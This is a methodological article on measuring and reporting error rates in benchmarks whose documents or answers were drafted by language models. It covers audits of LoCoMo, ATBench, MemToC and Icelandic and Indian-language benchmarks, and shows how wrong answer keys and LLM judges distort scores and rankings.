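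For a benchmark with LLM-drafted documents, the best plan is probably to use a model to find errors, correct them, freeze the corrected version, and then have people check a random sample. If they find and correct more errors, their estimated error rate describes the version before those corrections, as it did for DelegSearchBench.

### What the documentation should report

Only 18% of the papers with human annotators in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* gave an error rate at all. A rate is of little use without the details behind it. An invented benchmark of 1,000 articles, each with at most one seeded error during testing, could report its audit like this:

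| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Version audited | 1.0, after all corrections |
| Unit and definition of an error | An article with at least one false claim |
| Sample | 300 articles, drawn at random |
| Auditors | Two people who had not reviewed the drafts, with a specialist confirming each error |
| Observed rate | 9 of 300 (3.0%), 95% interval 1.6–5.6% |
| Unverifiable | 12 more articles with a claim nobody could settle |
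| Auditor sensitivity | 36 of 50 seeded errors found (72%) |
| Corrected rate | 4.2%, 95% interval about 1.4–6.9% |
| After the audit | Nine articles corrected in version 1.1, which nobody has audited |

With these details, a reader can work out that version 1.1 probably still has about 33 faulty articles. The table should also give separate results for any group of documents where errors are much more common.

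If a model did some of the checking, the documentation should name it and include its instructions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also recommends stating whether the rate is raw or corrected, how many examples people labelled to test the judge, how well it did on them, and what kinds of uncertainty the interval covers. For a targeted audit, the documentation should describe how the auditors chose the items and should not present the number of errors they found as a rate for the dataset.

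The individual verdicts are worth publishing too. Zhang released every correction next to the original annotation, usually with the page or calculation that settles it. Behnam and colleagues' released profiles of the ten people still include 455 claims that the audit could not support, each marked with its verdict, so that others can check the audit as well as the data.

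## What audits found, and what the errors do to scores

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a benchmark that tests how well a model remembers what two people told each other over several months. Two outside teams have since checked its answer key and found mistakes that had reached its users.

### How a model drafted LoCoMo's dialogues

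LoCoMo has ten conversations, averaging 588 turns over about 27 sessions. GPT-3.5 Turbo played both speakers. Each speaker began as four or five sentences from an older collection of chats, which the model expanded into a character with a name, an age and other personal details. Another OpenAI model invented up to 25 dated events for each character, covering 6 to 12 months, and linked causes to effects. In the prompt's example, starting a vegetable garden leads to harvesting tomatoes. In each session, the speakers worked from their character descriptions, a summary of earlier sessions and the events since the last one.

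The speakers could also send photos. The model wrote a caption for the intended photo and reduced the caption to search keywords, which software used to find an image on the web. A separate captioning model then described that image. So the keywords and the final description can differ, and a detail in the keywords may appear nowhere else.

Annotators edited nearly 15% of the turns, or roughly 880, and removed or replaced about 19% of the images. They corrected statements that conflicted with other turns and changed details to match the planned events. Not every edit corrected an error, since annotators also added a remark about a photo when one speaker reacted to it but the sender had not mentioned it.

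When a planned event never came up in conversation, annotators sometimes deleted it from the plan instead of changing the dialogue. LoCoMo also has a summarisation task whose answer key is the list of events, so keeping such events would have penalised a model for omitting something it could not have read.

### Ninety-nine wrong answers

Of LoCoMo's 1,986 questions, 446 are trick questions that a model should recognise as unanswerable, and the other 1,540 have ordinary answers. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports that 99 of these 1,540 answers (6.4%) are wrong. In 24 of them, the mistake is about who said something. Others get dates wrong. In one, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the key gives a Sunday. A third group contains facts that are not in the conversation. The post discloses no commercial interest, and it refers readers to a full list of the errors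 and the scripts, so others can check the count.

One of the wrong answers names a Ferrari 488 GTB. According to Penfield Labs, a model that reads the conversation has no way of knowing this:

| Place | Text |
|---|---|
| Dialogue | "this beauty" |
| Description of the photo | "a red sports car" |
| Image-search field | Ferrari 488 GTB |
| Answer key | Ferrari 488 GTB |

Maharana and colleagues report that the drafting model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the image-search keywords, whereas Penfield Labs describes the search field as text that annotators typed to find stock photos. If the model filled in this field, it invented the Ferrari as a search term, and the question writer copied it from a field that readers of the dialogue don't see. An annotator could still have typed this entry, because annotators replaced some images and the paper doesn't explain where the keywords for the replacements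 came from.

The make of the car may also appear elsewhere in the dialogue. *LazyMem* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of memory systems, describes a LoCoMo question whose answer requires both a mansion and a Ferrari, and a system that retrieved the Ferrari but missed the mansion. If this is the same car, either another turn names the make or the system's input included the search field. The second would be a problem for comparisons, because a system that loads the whole data file could answer a question that is impossible for one that loads only the dialogue.

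Yu and colleagues found wrong reference answers to 19 of 314 questions (6.1%), including wrong people, wrong dates and unsupported claims about time. The 314 were all the ordinary questions about the last two of the ten conversations, a selection reused from an earlier study, so they are not a random sample. Three annotators found the errors while checking how an LLM judge had marked the answers of 12 systems. Seeing up to 12 attempts at the same question probably helped them notice doubtful reference answers.

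The two rates are close, which makes 6% a believable error rate for LoCoMo's answers. But the teams may not have found the same errors. Comparing their lists for these 314 questions would show whether they did, and would also give a minimum estimate of how many errors both teams missed.

Neither team measured the error rate of the dialogues. The 15% edit rate covers dialogue turns before release and the 6.4% error rate covers answers after release, so together they don't show how much editing reduced errors. The answer error rate also doesn't measure errors in the dialogues, because a mistake like the Sunday one could occur in the answer key even if the dialogue were flawless, and a dialogue can contain a contradiction that no question tests. To find the dialogues' remaining error rate, auditors would have to check a random sample of sessions against the rest of each conversation.

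### Agent records with almost no wrong verdicts

Models drafted the source documents in *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) almost entirely. Each of the 1,000 records shows an AI agent carrying out a user's request with software tools, and the model under test must decide whether the agent behaved safely. A planning model chose the task and the point where the risk would appear. Other model calls then wrote the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' replies. Software removed records with malformed tool calls, and an LLM removed implausible records.

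Five authors then reviewed every remaining record. Two checked each one, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers changed only five verdicts (0.5%), four from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. Each unsafe record also has labels for the source of the risk, the type of failure and the resulting harm. The reviewers changed 165 of these labels across 129 records, about a quarter of the unsafe ones.

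In a separate test, three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe records independently. Their choices often differed from the corrected labels:

| Label | Changed in the audit | Students who chose a different label |
|---|---|---|
| Source of risk | 12.9% | 15.3% |
| Type of failure | 13.5% | 32.7% |
| Harm | 6.8% | 15.3% |

Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement over failure types to categories with similar meanings. Anchoring may also have contributed, because the auditors were checking existing labels while the students chose their own. A model that names a different failure type from the key therefore isn't necessarily wrong. But the best model matched the key only 16.5% of the time, which is too low for ambiguous categories alone to explain.

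The audit corrected labels, so its figures don't show how many records contradict themselves. The students' realism ratings are more relevant, but they are still weak evidence about consistency because a realistic record can contain a contradiction. The students gave the records an average of 4.09 out of 5 for realism, and they rated the users' requests lowest of all the parts of a record. Li and colleagues suggest that simulated users put all the background into one message, whereas real users often explain themselves over several.

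### Wrong values made without a language model

Some errors in synthetic benchmarks come from sources other than an LLM. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model keeps a correct answer when a tool returns a wrong one. In one example, a model correctly named Harry Morgan as the actor who played Colonel Potter in *M\*A\*S\*H*, then changed its answer after a tool returned McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer.

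Software produced the wrong values for 426 of the 575 questions, either by taking them from Wikidata or by changing a date according to fixed rules. Two annotators wrote the other 149. Reviewers rejected about 12% of the sampled automatic values, while the team's target was 3%. Many of the rejected values concerned legendary or pre-modern figures, for whom Wikidata lists no citizenship that the software could use to pick a similar person.

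The annotators then reviewed all 575 questions. They passed 503, corrected wrong values in 39 and excluded 33, which left 542. The 72 corrected or excluded questions are 12.5% of the set, but they include questions that gave away their answer or made no sense on their own, so this rate doesn't measure how often a language model invents facts.

### Corrected and uncorrected questions in Icelandic

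*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) compares finished Icelandic benchmarks from several teams. Three of its authors rated samples of each benchmark as valid, flawed, or severely flawed. Two of the benchmarks contain questions and answers that a model drafted from Wikipedia articles. People corrected the GPT-4o drafts in IcelandicQA, but nobody corrected the Gemini 1.5 Pro drafts in MultiWikiQA.

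Fewer than half of the 250 sampled MultiWikiQA items were valid. One question is about the parents of Sigurjón Nordal, but the answer key lists the parents of the philosopher Salvör Nordal. The supplied article is about Salvör and doesn't mention a Sigurjón. IcelandicQA was much better but also had some invalid items.

Human correction is a likely reason for the difference, but the drafting models and instructions also differed. The raters sometimes knew which benchmarks people had corrected, which the authors acknowledge could have biased the ratings. The raters also judged only the questions and answers. They used the Wikipedia articles as evidence without checking them, so the results don't measure errors in source documents.

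The same study shows that translation quality can vary widely even when the drafting model is the same. Two organisations used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate the same American science questions into Icelandic. The raters found 55% of one translation valid and 7% severely flawed, while the other was 20% valid and 37% severely flawed. Even the better version changed Louis Pasteur's name to Louis Guðmundsson in a question about his method of treating milk.

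Human involvement is also hard to confirm from a benchmark's description. Belebele's builders say they used no machine translation for the reading test. In the Icelandic version, the correct answer to one question should be the country Turkey, but it is given as the Icelandic word for the bird. The raters concluded that at least some translators had used translation software.

### Translations that passed an automatic check

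In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), NVIDIA and AI4Bharat used LLMs to translate English benchmarks into Indian languages and an LLM judge to score each translation out of 100. Translations that scored at least 98 passed. A model corrected the others, and the judge scored them again. About 90% passed on the first attempt, and almost half of the rest passed after correction.

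Native speakers then reviewed a random 20% of the translations that had passed and all those that had failed twice. They judged 26.9% of the passed translations they reviewed invalid, which is the judge's false-accept rate. Of the translations that had failed twice, 54.8% needed changes. The judge was therefore useful for flagging possible problems, but passing it was weak evidence that a translation was sound.

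The team added the reviewers' corrections to the release, but the reviewers had checked only a fifth of the accepted translations. If the rest are invalid at the same 26.9% rate, about 21.5% of all accepted translations are still invalid (0.8 × 26.9%). This estimate may be too high because, according to a caption in the paper, the sample came only from translations that had needed correction.

The rates varied widely by language. Reviewers judged 95.9% of the Nepali translations valid but only 46.6% of the Tamil ones. They also edited 60.3% of the Nepali translations they reviewed, so most of those edits must have improved translations that were already valid. An overall rate of 26.9% would mislead anyone using only the Nepali or Tamil version.

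### Why the rates can't be averaged

The audits counted different things at different stages:

| Audit | What a model drafted | What people judged | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo (Penfield Labs) | Dialogues | Answers in the released key | 6.4% |
| LoCoMo (Yu and colleagues) | Dialogues | Answers about two conversations | 6.1% |
| ATBench, verdicts | Agent records | Safe or unsafe, before correction | 0.5% |
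| ATBench, finer labels | Agent records | Unsafe records with any wrong label, before correction | 26.0% |
| MemToC | None of the wrong values | Questions and wrong values, before correction | 12.5% |
| MultiWikiQA, Icelandic | Questions and answers | Released questions and answers | Over 50% |
| Indian-language benchmarks | Translations | Translations accepted by an LLM judge | 26.9% |

Averaging 6.4%, 0.5%, 12.5% and 26.9% gives 11.6%, which isn't the error rate of any dataset. ATBench's rate could be either 0.5% or 26%, depending on which labels are counted. Weighting the rates by the number of items would still count a wrong date and a clumsy translation as the same kind of error.

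The stage at which faults are counted matters as much as the unit. ATBench's 0.5% covers faults that reviewers corrected before release, while LoCoMo's 6.4% covers faults that remained after release. Comparing the two figures therefore provides no evidence that agent records are safer to draft than dialogues.

Penfield Labs compares its 6.4% error rate with the 3.3% average that an earlier study found across ten widely used machine-learning datasets. The rate is high by the standards of older benchmarks, but the comparison doesn't show that LLM drafting caused the difference.

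### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose a system answers a share *a* of the sound questions correctly. The key is wrong for a share *e* of all questions, and the system's answer matches the wrong key for a share *w* of those. Its observed score is

observed = *a*(1 − *e*) + *we*

The first part is credit for correct answers to sound questions. The second is credit for agreeing with mistakes. With LoCoMo's error rate of 6.4%, two invented systems would score as follows:

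| System | Correct on sound questions | Matches with wrong keys | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0% | 88.9% |
| B | 92% | 60% | 90.0% |

System A is three percentage points better than System B but scores 1.1 percentage points lower. On 1,540 questions, A gets about 1,369 points and B gets about 1,385, but 59 of B's points are for wrong answers.

If both systems match wrong keys equally often, the errors lower the gap slightly but leave the order unchanged. In the example, A's lead would shrink from 3 points to 2.8. The order reverses only if B matches wrong keys often enough to make up for its lower accuracy, which happens when

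*a*ₐ − *a*ᵦ < (*w*ᵦ − *w*ₐ) × *e* ÷ (1 − *e*)

If 6.4% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong and system B matches those wrong keys 60 percentage points more often than system A, the errors can hide a true lead for A of up to 4.1 points. The largest lead they can hide is 6.8 points, and only if B matches every wrong key and A matches none.

One system might match more wrong keys than another because it reads the search field that contains the Ferrari, makes the same calendar mistake as the person or model that wrote the key, or saw the key in training. The 60% in the example is invented, but anyone can measure the real value by scoring each system separately on the questions whose keys are wrong.

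Penfield Labs calculates that a perfect system would score at most 93.6% on LoCoMo, assuming it never gets credit on the 99 faulty questions. If the audit's list is right, a system that scores 96% must have received credit on at least 37 of them, even if it answered every sound question correctly. A score above 93.6% is therefore a reason to check the system's input, its training data and the marking.

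A larger test would reduce the margin of error from chance, which is about 1.5 points for a score near 90% on 1,540 questions. The effect of wrong answer keys would stay the same if the new questions had the same share of errors.

### When the marking is wrong too

The formula assumes that the marking is accurate, but many LoCoMo scores come from an LLM judge that compares each answer with the key. Penfield Labs tested GPT-4o mini, a common judge for this benchmark, by giving it a deliberately wrong answer to each of the 1,540 questions. The judge accepted 62.8% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but passed nearly two thirds of vague answers that were on topic but gave none of the details.

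Such a judge favours vague systems. Suppose system C answers 70% of questions correctly and makes specific errors on the rest, of which the judge accepts 11%. System D answers only 60% correctly but is vague on the rest, and the judge accepts 63% of those answers. If the judge accepts all the correct answers, C scores 73% and D scores 85%, so the less accurate system ranks higher even if the answer key has no errors.

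Yu and colleagues found the opposite problem in ordinary use. They had people check 3,768 decisions by a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on LoCoMo. Of its 294 errors, 293 were rejections of correct answers. For example, it sometimes failed to match "last week" to the date in the key. Both results can be right, because Penfield Labs used a different judge and wrote its wrong answers to test that judge's limits. Its 62.8% therefore shows how a judge can fail but is a poor estimate of how often that happens in ordinary use.

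Correcting the judge's mistakes raised the systems' scores by 4 to 11 points and changed some rankings. The memory system NanoMemory had scored 68%, just ahead of two simple search methods with 67% and 66%. After the correction, it had 72% and both search methods had 74%. All these scores still include the other source of error, the 19 questions with wrong answer keys.

### Whether synthetic questions preserve a ranking

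A benchmark with the wrong scores may still put systems in the right order. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant passages in a document collection and a model uses them to write an answer. The documents were real, but GPT-4o wrote 100 questions with answers for each of four collections. The researchers compared the resulting system rankings with those from 94 to 100 human questions per collection.

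They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of systems:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Four systems form six pairs, so if only one pair differs in order between the rankings, tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

In the first experiment, the researchers kept the answering model the same and varied how many passages it received and how relevant the passages had to be. The synthetic and human questions mostly gave similar rankings of the four settings. Average tau was 0.84 when BLEU, a measure of word overlap, scored the answers, and 0.67 for a measure of similarity in meaning. But it was only 0.08 for a measure of whether the search had put the most useful passages first. One passage was usually enough for a synthetic question,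 while the human questions often needed several.

The second experiment kept the search the same and changed the answering model. The models' rankings on human and synthetic questions often differed, and on some measures tau was negative. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that GPT-4o's questions were simpler and more specific. For example, a human question in one collection asked how many state parks Virginia has, which depends on the year, while a synthetic question asked which award an actor had won at a particular film festival in 2009. The second is that GPT-4o was also one of the models under test, and its style may have favoured its own answers.

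These results are a useful warning, but each comparison covers only four or five systems, and the models are now several generations old. With about 100 questions per set, two sets of human-written questions might also have ranked similar models differently. The study didn't compare two such sets, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was chance. Nobody corrected GPT-4o's questions either, so the test was harsher than a fair test of a reviewed benchmark would be.

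For two of the four collections, the human benchmarks used questions from real users, but a model had drafted the answers and experts had edited them. The study therefore shows more about the effect of synthetic questions than of drafted answers. It doesn't test the effect of drafted source documents, because both sets of questions used the same real documents. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* comes closer to testing this, because its passages were edited by a model or by people, and the ranking changed there too.

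### What happens when builders repair a benchmark

Comparing the same models' scores before and after a benchmark is repaired also shows how much its errors matter. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat cleaned MILU, a benchmark of questions from Indian examinations, by removing more than 3,500 entries and repairing about 750. Many of these entries were missing a figure, a passage or part of the question. Three models each scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher after the cleaning, so the gaps between them changed by no more than 0.2 points. No model drafted these questions, but the result illustrates the simple case in the formula, where errors affect all systems about equally.

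Repairs to MemToC changed its findings. In an earlier version, annotators replaced 271 of 276 wrong tool results with different wrong ones. All five models then followed wrong results 15 to 22 percentage points more often, presumably because the new values were more believable. The apparent gains from better prompts disappeared. A later rebuild, which used separate questions instead of steps in longer chains, moved one model from the bottom to the top of the ranking for keeping its correct answers.

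By contrast, Varlamov and colleagues list removing 24 questions with wrong answers among the changes that had little effect. Auditors who checked only the answer key would have found those questions but missed the unconvincing tool results, which distorted the findings far more. Auditors of a drafted source document should therefore check whether the text makes the task realistic as well as whether the key is right.

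Users of a benchmark can run a similar test without waiting for a new version by scoring every system twice, once on all the questions and once without those an audit marked as faulty. In the example with systems A and B, the second scores would be the true figures, 95% and 92%. This doesn't work if the auditors found the errors mainly by examining one system's failures, as Zhang did with MMLongBench-Doc-V2.
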